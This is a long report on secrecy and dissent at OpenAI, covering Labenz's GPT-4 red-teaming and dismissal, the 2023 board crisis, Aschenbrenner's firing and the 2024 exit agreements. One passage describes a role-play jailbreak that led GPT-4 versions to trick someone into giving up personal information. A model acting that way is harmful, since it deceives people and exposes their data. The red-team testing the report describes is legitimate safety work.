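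The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz, who had been using it for two months, was astonished. He remembers the board member saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to", though he says he has replayed the memory so often that it may be distorted. The member thanked him and promised to look into his concerns.

Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team called him to a video meeting and dismissed him for talking to people outside OpenAI, which he admitted doing. According to Labenz, they found out from a fellow tester he had consulted. He believes the tester feared that spreading news of such powerful AI would speed up the race. Labenz
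revealed less in that conversation than in those with his friends outside, because the tester already had access to the model, but it was the one OpenAI learned about. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

Labenz told Koch it was "an interesting question" whether the dismissal was retaliation. He had described an unreleased product to outsiders, which many companies would punish whatever the motive. He had also got round an instruction not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, by trying individual questions by hand. But the dismissal came almost directly after he spoke to the board member, and OpenAI had given him nobody else to ask. He thought the company might have removed him for skipping a level in the chain of command even if he had consulted no one.

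When OpenAI dismissed Labenz, he had begun to help METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then part of the Alignment Research Center. He asked whether OpenAI would try to stop him from continuing. By his account, the staff replied that they could not control whom METR worked with, but would consider whether those people could be trusted when deciding whether to renew METR's access. Labenz told Koch that the remark "really chilled" him, and he took it as "a pretty overt threat". OpenAI may have meant only that it would check who could see its confidential material. Even so, the remark meant that his involvement could put METR's access at risk, and METR was the one organisation where he could have gone on testing the model with colleagues.

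OpenAI does not appear to have given a public account of the dismissal, so Labenz's recollection is the only known source for what its staff said. OpenAI thanked him by name in the system card's list of testers.

### "A little crazy making"

The testing took up nearly all of Labenz's time. He told Koch that deciding what to do about it was "consuming" and "a little crazy making". He kept imagining himself as a hero who went public and appeared in *The New Yorker* or on television. He noticed that he could grow fond of these fantasies if he let himself, and he had to fight them.

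Few of the people discussed so far have admitted to this temptation. Someone who imagines being celebrated for a disclosure has a motive to believe the danger is great enough to justify it, and a person deciding alone has nobody to point this out. Labenz was proud of his behaviour, but thought a little more stress elsewhere in his life might easily have led him to a much worse decision. He said the anonymous advice service Koch's organisation now runs would have helped him.

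He has said little about how the episode affected his private life. He wrote that he had neglected his life for two months and had other things to catch up on, and he remembered leaving the project "in a daze", but he does not describe lost sleep, illness or damaged friendships. He also found the work thrilling and was sorry to lose it, so the case is better evidence of how secrecy affects judgement than of lasting harm to health.

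### Better than it had looked

After the dismissal, Labenz considered going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It used GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested, and he took this to mean that the company was trying out its safeguards on a less risky model. He ran his old red-team prompts on ChatGPT the first day. The new safeguards worked far better than anything he had seen during the project, though people quickly found ways around them. He emailed OpenAI to say how glad he was.

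OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, about six months after it finished training the model, and Labenz learned that Microsoft researchers had also been studying it in depth. If he had known about their work, he wrote, he probably would not have worked nearly as hard. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation "was always better than it appeared to me" as a tester. He told Koch that OpenAI had made its own work look far worse than it was, mostly by refusing to answer questions to which it had fairly good answers.

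Other evidence broadly supports this revision. Murgia found that many testers thought OpenAI had been rigorous, and those who worked on security said the model's answers became much safer during testing. Labenz saw only three or four versions before he had to leave, so the dismissal may have cut him off from the evidence that would have reassured him. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, though it called the remaining safeguards "brittle".

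He was right that the early safety version of the model failed, and one fault he reported lasted for more than a year. His prompt told the model to play a criminal and trick someone into giving away personal information. It worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, although he wrote to OpenAI after each update, and even then a subtler prompt still worked. His mistake was to treat an unfinished safeguard as a sign of how seriously the whole company took safety. Some of what later reassured him was only a promise, such as OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to use 20 per cent of its computing power on controlling future systems.

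### How secrecy distorts an insider's judgement

Labenz's case shows how a company's secrecy can inflate a worry. He could see one alarming part of the work but not the parts that might have balanced it. When he asked about those parts, the company's refusal to tell him looked like another bad sign. His friends outside the company knew even less than he did, so they could not correct him, and the staff who knew more had orders not to. The company then removed him, giving as its reason that he had consulted his friends.

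Secrecy can also hide a real danger. If OpenAI had had no plan, its staff could have given Labenz the same assurances, and a more trusting tester would have accepted them. The board member, whose job was to oversee the company, apparently knew too little about GPT-4 to be worried. The argument is that secrecy makes an insider's judgement less reliable, not that worried insiders usually exaggerate. Secrecy may help explain why about half of the employees in AIWI's survey doubted their ability to judge a risk.

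Labenz did not ask OpenAI to tell every outside tester everything, which no company can do. A few sentences about the conditions for release might have been enough. After ChatGPT's launch, he wrote to OpenAI that showing testers such disturbing material and telling them nothing was bad for their mental health and would leave some of them "radicalized". By his account, OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he gave it substantial credit for doing things differently. It had told METR enough about how it made the model for METR to draw firmer conclusions than METR's own tests would have allowed.

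### Why an employee would have had it harder

Labenz described his situation as "relatively easy mode". His income did not depend on OpenAI, and he owned none of its equity. He had not taken a fee for testing, although most of the testers Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour. He also had friends who understood the subject and enough free time to think. An employee in his place could have lost a salary, very valuable shares and daily contact with colleagues.

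Yet he kept most of the story to himself for a year. In the March 2023 episode he said only that "the program wound down". One reason was that any account, however careful, would have sounded like an attack on OpenAI. Another was that his team was proud that OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, and he did not want to damage the relationship.

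## Loyalty and lost trust at OpenAI, 2023–2024

Labenz told his full story only after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. He got his job back five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him soon lost their seats.

Two people at OpenAI lost the trust of some colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, had secretly helped prepare Altman's removal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher, had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and later declined to sign a staff letter demanding Altman's return.

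Much of the evidence about the removal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they had reason to draw out criticism of him. Sutskever had reasons to protect the company, since he owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He was also describing events from two years earlier and often said he did not remember. But he was under oath, and several of his answers were unflattering to him, which makes them easier to believe.

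### "At least a year"

Sutskever had turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He became close to Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, and officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. Brockman said he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

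In October 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for a long time, but said he had been considering it for "at least a year". He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures from the board eventually created that majority.

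Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence, according to a Reuters report of the trial carried by Business Standard, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. During that year he could talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to the same report, they had discussed Altman's behaviour "for a long time" and had also discussed removing him. In his deposition, however, Sutskever said the directors had requested his main document once their talks with him were under way.

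Murati had first complained openly. In September 2022 she wrote a list of criticisms and apparently gave it directly to Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). She said that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his worries about her work to her instead of to others. Sutskever's document later included a section titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". He evidently believed that Altman had punished her for speaking up, although he had not checked with the human-resources executive who sat in on some of their meetings.

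In 2023 Sutskever took his complaints to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He had had little contact with Toner or McCauley before. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots, including those of text messages between Altman and Brockman, came from Murati. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

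### Why Sutskever hid the memo

When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not sent the memo to Altman, he replied that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. When the lawyer asked what a leak would have done, he said only that it was "a generalized concern". He thought he had probably shown Murati the final version, and he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI.

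Sutskever's fear of Altman's reaction was reasonable. Altman and Brockman held two of the six board seats, so the loss of a single vote would have left the board evenly split. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, at one point expressing support for the idea. Altman therefore had some reason to consider Sutskever an ally only weeks before Sutskever voted with Toner to dismiss him. Toner's departure might have ended the majority against Altman.

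The secrecy also made the memo harder to check. Sutskever cited the experiences of several executives without having asked them about those experiences, and he repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs that he had heard only from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to these people, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. He admitted that he had thought he knew what happened in one episode but had only heard about it, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

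Any additional witness could have warned Altman, so a secret inquiry was likely to rest on few sources. Secrecy does not explain everything, though. The memo suggested that the directors talk to at least two named researchers, but Sutskever never discussed with the other directors whether anyone had done so. He said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The staff letter

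On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever thought the staff would not "feel strongly either way". He was wrong, but he had little chance to find out because he had kept the matter from nearly all of them.

Brockman resigned, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By the Monday, employees were signing a letter that threatened to join him there unless the board resigned and brought him back. Field counted more than 750 signatures. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gave more than 700 out of about 770 employees. At least nine in ten therefore signed, and roughly 20 to 70 people did not.

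Employees had reasons to sign besides confidence in Altman. Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much less risky than usual, and a collapse of the company could have made employees' shares worthless. Abstaining was also conspicuous, because hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show that they wanted Altman back, and colleagues could see who had not.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he did not sign "despite pressure to do so". He did not say who had pressed him or how, so the remark is weak evidence of a campaign against employees who refused. Patel suggested that only about eight had refused, and Aschenbrenner answered that it was "not that many". He thought the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who had both left OpenAI by then. Leike and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner also worked.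 OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

By the Monday morning, Aschenbrenner thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. A manager would have been wrong to take his missing signature as support for Altman's removal.

### What the staff objected to

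The letter said "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardized the company's work and mission. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also criticized the directors' handling of it, testifying that it was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear explanation. Murati said the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*. Sutskever himself told the court that the directors had acted on poor legal advice.

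Much of the anger was therefore about a sudden decision that nobody had explained. The letter cannot show how employees would have reacted to the complaints against Altman, because the board had not told them what the complaints were. If the directors had published the evidence, some staff might have found it convincing, while others might have accepted Altman's defence. He testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

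An open complaint might also have failed long before the board voted, as Sutskever had feared. Secrecy allowed the directors to act, but it left them with almost no supporters among the staff afterward.

### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the dismissal and did not know at first that Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman and the staff. He was also increasingly at odds with the other directors. They held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the others as much more supportive. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that might be true, but thought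 it definitely wasn't then.

On Monday 20 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in ousting Sam Altman (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He also signed the staff letter. He told the court in 2026 that this was a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and that he thought the company would be destroyed otherwise. In an earlier deposition, he told Musk's lawyer that he had not worried that weekend about losing his shares.

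Sutskever lost his seat on the board and later, in May 2024, formally left OpenAI. He seems to have stayed away from the office in between, though the evidence is indirect. In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that few things would have reassured him more than news that Sutskever was fully back and working in the office again. That implies Sutskever was not, but leaves open whether the company kept him out, colleagues made him unwelcome or he preferred not to come. Sutskever said he resigned because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

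### How isolated was Sutskever?

The public farewells were warm, with Altman calling Sutskever "a dear friend" and Brockman thanking him for officiating at his wedding. Such statements are usually worded carefully, and two years later the friendships looked much weaker. In October 2025 Sutskever said he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman about 15 months earlier, so he had evidently been in touch with both after he resigned. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court in 2026 that Sutskever had been estranged from both men since Altman's removal, despite attempts to repair the relationship.

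It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy. Sutskever had written a memo against Brockman and helped remove him from the board, which would have strained the friendship even if he had told Brockman beforehand. But because Sutskever kept the memo secret, Brockman had no chance to answer it before Sutskever acted on it.

Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, and the evidence does not show that he ended up alone. He told the court that he felt he had "put [his] life into" OpenAI, and WIRED's reporter thought he seemed dejected about no longer being part of it. He has not said publicly how the crisis affected his health.

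### Murati's hidden part

Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but within days she was working for his return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning, mostly about whether he could come back. Her signature was first on the staff letter, which also objected that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive. Employees, most of them presumably unaware of her role, were therefore defending her against the directors she had helped to persuade.

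Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strengthened the board's own. She said Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that these conversations with the board had been a significant factor in Altman's dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind".

Murati gave a different explanation. She had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that it would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly. Her position was coherent, since a person can document a manager's faults for the board without wanting the board to dismiss him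 overnight. But it does not explain why she did not tell her staff about her own part.

Murati remained chief technology officer until September 2024, when she and two senior research executives announced their departures on the same day, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*. Colleagues knew about Sutskever's vote immediately, while Murati's role came out gradually in news reports and then in court. This may help explain why she kept her position longer than he did, but their roles also differed, since she had only provided material to those who voted to dismiss Altman. Her testimony and the trial coverage do not include her staff's reaction when they found out.

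### Management or safety?

The board's vague statement led to many online theories about what the directors had discovered. Sutskever testified that he had acted because of Altman's conduct. On the first page of his memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said her concerns were "completely management related". According to Fortune (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

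These complaints still had some connection to safety. Sutskever thought such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The directors were also supposed to supervise a company that might build AGI, which they could not do if the chief executive misled them. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without properly informing the board.

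Murati's and Sutskever's accounts overlap most clearly on a safety review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that examined models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Sutskever's memo described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In the deposition, he said he did not know whether that model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. If Murati was right, Altman made a false statement about a safety procedure, but her account doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

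Fear about safety was much more obvious in the months that followed. Mowshowitz listed seven people who had worked on safety and left within six months of the crisis, among them Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and some who later fought over their exit terms. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman's opponents lost some of their colleagues' trust, but Altman was losing trust too. An insider told Vox, in an article Mowshowitz quoted, that safety-minded employees had lost faith in him bit by bit, "like dominoes falling one by one".

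### A memo to the board

Aschenbrenner challenged OpenAI openly from the beginning, at least internally. In 2023 he wrote a memo under his own name arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or most important technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who, he said, mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

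By his account, the directors then pressed the leadership about security, and within days he learned the leaders were very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone there also told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He conceded he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

OpenAI has disputed part of the chronology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, that executives told the staff that April, and that Aschenbrenner sent his memo after the breach. In a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined the company. That conflicts with his account, in which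 the incident came after the memo, unless he meant a different incident.

The board was an internal channel, responsible for overseeing the executives Aschenbrenner was criticising. Labenz had also got into trouble in 2022, soon after he approached a director, although OpenAI said it was because he had talked to outsiders. If the two men's accounts are accurate, the company's managers seem to have treated talking to the board as a breach of discipline in both cases.

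### Questions about loyalty

In the spring of 2024 OpenAI called Aschenbrenner in to talk with a lawyer, and he said the conversation quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how secure AGI development should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. The company then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, searched his digital records and fired him that April.

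OpenAI told employees that Aschenbrenner had leaked information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared several months earlier with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal at the time and that he had removed a sensitive reference first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

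He said the company also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. By his account, it also objected to his discussing government control of AGI with outsiders, and cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months before. A colleague who heard about this would have had good reason to stop confiding in anyone over the company's systems.

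Aschenbrenner said the security memo was a major reason he was fired. He remembered being told that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was that he had already been warned about the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

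The two statements conflict, but perhaps less than they seem to. OpenAI may have meant that it did not punish him for his opinion of its security, even if it held against him the warning he received for going to the board. An employee who reads both statements would learn that the company distinguishes between raising a concern and taking it over the managers' heads. The questions about loyalty are harder for OpenAI to explain if the only issue was a leaked document. But Aschenbrenner is the only source for those questions, and OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

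### What colleagues thought of Aschenbrenner

It is unclear whether the memo and the unsigned letter had turned his colleagues against him. OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before it fired him, and he said Sutskever had supported the promotion, saying "We're lucky to have him." After the dismissal he spoke to a few dozen former colleagues, and by his account all of them thought the firing was insane. People who disapproved of him were less likely to call, so these conversations are weak evidence of what the rest of the company thought. OpenAI also fired Pavel Izmailov, another safety researcher, at the same time and for the same stated reason.

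*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) gives a more varied picture of him, based on interviews with more than a dozen of his friends, acquaintances and former colleagues, among others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in the same period, admired his willingness to take on neglected projects. A current researcher recalled that he was "never afraid to be astringent at meetings" and annoyed senior people to an alarming degree. A former employee found him "a bit abrasive". Both complaints were about his manner, and neither person said he was wrong about security.

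Some colleagues also doubted his discretion. Two people told Goldman they had heard him tell another company's chief executive at a holiday party how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the executive both denied this through representatives, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal from OpenAI.

He has described little personal harm. He turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity because accepting it required signing an exit agreement, but he told Patel that he was extremely grateful for his time at the company. He had previously worked for a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he called the exchange's sudden collapse in 2022 "incredibly tough". He said of his dismissal only that it was "a shame how it went down".

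Aschenbrenner's reputation among people who worried about AI suffered more from what he did after OpenAI dismissed him. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AGI would arrive soon and urging the United States to stay ahead of China. He also launched an investment fund based on the same forecast, which managed more than $1.5 billion by late 2025. He started it so soon after his dismissal that some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI. A former governance researcher there told Goldman that some people who feared an AI catastrophe now disliked him because "they basically think he sold out". Sholto Douglas, a friend at Anthropic, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain influence by betting his own money on his beliefs.

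## Exit agreements and anonymous signatures at OpenAI, 2024

The exit agreement that Aschenbrenner declined to sign had been standard at OpenAI for years, but few people outside the company knew its terms until the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described them in May 2024. According to her article, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted, the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

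Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he was free to say what the company had asked of him. William Saunders, a safety researcher, signed, and for almost four months he gave no public reason for leaving.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a "general release" to keep their vested equity, and the original terms gave them 60 days to do so. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also barred employees from criticizing the company or mentioning that ban. Employees could therefore spend years earning equity and learn of these conditions only when they left.

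*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quoted some of the clauses. In one, the employee promised "now and forever" to keep the terms secret from "any other person", with no exception in the quoted text for a husband or wife. Another made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". Because this clause set no upper limit, the post argued, former employees who published a critical article might in principle owe the company more than they owned.

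Some employees had little time to find out whether a court would enforce their exit agreements. Saunders said OpenAI gave him seven days to sign and discouraged him from speaking to a lawyer first, according to Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024). The article also cites Vox's finding that the company had resisted requests for more time from at least two employees. OpenAI seems to have given way to people who insisted, but an employee who did not know that might well have signed within the week.

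People who signed still depended on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's "equity" was a right to a share of future profits, which in practice holders could cash in only at sales that OpenAI organised. CNBC reported that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million worth, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. If the company shut a critic out of future sales, that person's equity would be worth little, even if OpenAI never formally cancelled it.

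Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, wrote that he had signed the exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). He had left on good terms, according to The Decoder. Others who signed had serious complaints about the company, but outsiders could not tell them apart from Hilton as long as they all kept to the agreement.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

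Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, hoping that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Altman appeared to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI.

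He understood from the exit papers that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. In a public statement that June, he wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up later was more important. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. By his account, the company accepted this and they parted ways.

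On LessWrong he estimated that the equity had been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, though he was unsure how to value it. He explained that the family had given up $85 for every $15 they still had. TIME put the equity at about $2 million, which would have left the family with about $350,000 if both figures are roughly right. He told readers that his family was doing fine and asked them not to worry.

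His wife knew why they were giving up the money. If they had kept it, the secrecy clause might have stopped him from telling friends why he never criticized his old employer.

Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, even though he refused the exit agreement. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but he could not support this with unpublished details. One reader tried to get around this by asking what "hypothetical" concerns might lead somebody in his position to quit. At first Kokotajlo had no particular criticism he wanted to make. He wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, that media attention scared him a bit, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

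Forum readers discussed raising money to replace part of what Kokotajlo had lost. Others thought the money would do more good if spent on a lawsuit, because a court ruling would protect everyone who left later. Kokotajlo thanked them for their support. This discussion could not have happened if he had signed the exit agreement, because readers would not have known that he had faced a choice.

Some former colleagues also supported Kokotajlo publicly once the terms were known. Gretchen Krueger, who resigned from her policy job at OpenAI in the same period, praised him for refusing to sign and making the terms public, according to The Decoder. She warned that technology companies can divide people who want to hold them accountable, and so weaken them. Hilton described his own agreement in public a few days after Piper's article. In his June statement, Kokotajlo told former colleagues he had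 "much love and respect" for them and invited them to contact him with questions or criticism. He did not mention any lost friendships or damage to his health. These statements are public and mostly come from people who agreed with him, so they do not show how colleagues who stayed at OpenAI treated him in private.

Kokotajlo eventually kept his equity, although the couple believed it was gone when they made their decision. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's equity, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other current and former employees without charge, wrote that the company had restored Kokotajlo's.

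### William Saunders says "no comment"

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and led a team of four that studied the inner workings of language models. He resigned on 15 February 2024. He later posted a short notice on LessWrong under the name William_S, describing his projects and giving his resignation date but no reason for leaving. When a reader asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". A truthful answer would probably have counted as criticism, and he could not explain his silence without revealing the agreement.

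One reader asked whether he had signed a secrecy agreement and said that a refusal to answer would suggest he had. Another said that several former employees had gone quiet when asked the same question, and concluded that they must all have signed an agreement they could not mention. Piper's article soon confirmed this.

Others found the silence reassuring. One suggested that there might be nothing interesting to leak, and that Saunders and the rest had left over ordinary office politics. Another argued that a catastrophe probably was not close, because people who believed it was would have broken their agreements. This argument has some force for people who hold that belief, but Saunders's worry was less immediate. He thought OpenAI was handling a growing risk badly, and someone with that worry might reasonably hesitate to risk millions of dollars by saying so on a forum.

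One reader asked whether people who had all signed such agreements could at least talk to one another about why they had quit, and "commiserate about the costs of their silence". Somebody replied that they would first have to find out who else had signed, and the agreement forbade them to disclose their own in order to ask. Two former colleagues might therefore have avoided the subject, each concluding that the other had no complaints. No former employee has described exactly this, but the ban did mislead people who followed the company closely. During the board crisis, Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, had wondered why so few current and former employees spoke out, and had attributed it mostly to social pressure. In June 2024 he wrote that the agreements now seemed an even bigger factor.

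By then Saunders was speaking openly. He told TIME that he had joined in 2021 hoping the company would face questions such as how much power people would have in a society where machines could do their jobs. He thought that after the release of ChatGPT, the company had put off those questions to release products. He had also raised safety concerns inside the company and told Business Insider that they were "not adequately addressed". His fears included human extinction and the use of AI to help build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

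In September Saunders (2024) repeated this in testimony to the US Senate, saying "I resigned from OpenAI because I lost faith" and that he no longer expected the company to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He said in a podcast interview, quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, that he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". In an essay he recalled that while at OpenAI he sometimes dreamed about what would have happened if he had been a nuclear physicist.

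These statements describe his reasons in detail but contain little about what he told friends or family between February and June, or how he felt during those months. His first answer, "no comment", was uninformative, since he could have said the same if he had left because of a quarrel over pay.

In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". The exit agreement made it harder for them to compare their reasons after leaving, but it cannot explain why they didn't act together while they were still employees.

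### OpenAI's explanation

On 18 May, Altman replied to the first Vox article. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have appeared in any of OpenAI's documents. He took the blame, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

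Four days later Vox published a second article, based on leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures make it harder to believe that Altman did not know how the company was using the provision, but they do not prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign contracts without reading them closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to staff for the language, which had been standard since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago", he wrote, according to Business Insider, and he called the delay his own fault.

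OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's equity appears to be true, and no former employee has publicly contradicted it. But the claim does not answer the main complaint, because the threat worked without being carried out. Hilton signed because of the threat, and testing whether the company was bluffing would have meant former employees risking most of what they had earned.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their equity and would not. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

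Some recipients of the message were still uneasy. Saunders noted the wording that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. He told Business Insider that the company had not made clear whether critics could take part in future equity sales, and he accused Altman of trying to "minimize and downplay" what had happened. He believed that speaking to TIME might cost him equity worth millions of dollars.

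The news also reached OpenAI employees who had not known about the terms. According to CNBC, an employee who resigned soon afterwards wrote in an internal Slack channel that the reports had left them "shocked and angered". The employee wrote that their trust was "completely broken" after hearing the leadership's answers.

### Trying to work out who was still bound

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees to help identify who was still unable to speak. It estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. Several people on the list now had jobs evaluating or regulating AI companies, including at the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. The paper argued that nobody could trust such officials to judge OpenAI while a contract might forbid them to criticise it.

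Their proposal borrowed from the "warrant canary". Some internet companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete it if they receive one. The deletion warns customers even though the company is forbidden to mention the order. It was too late for former OpenAI employees to publish such a statement before signing exit agreements, so the proposal was to ask people who were free to speak to say now that they were. As more people replied, the silence of the others would become more noticeable.

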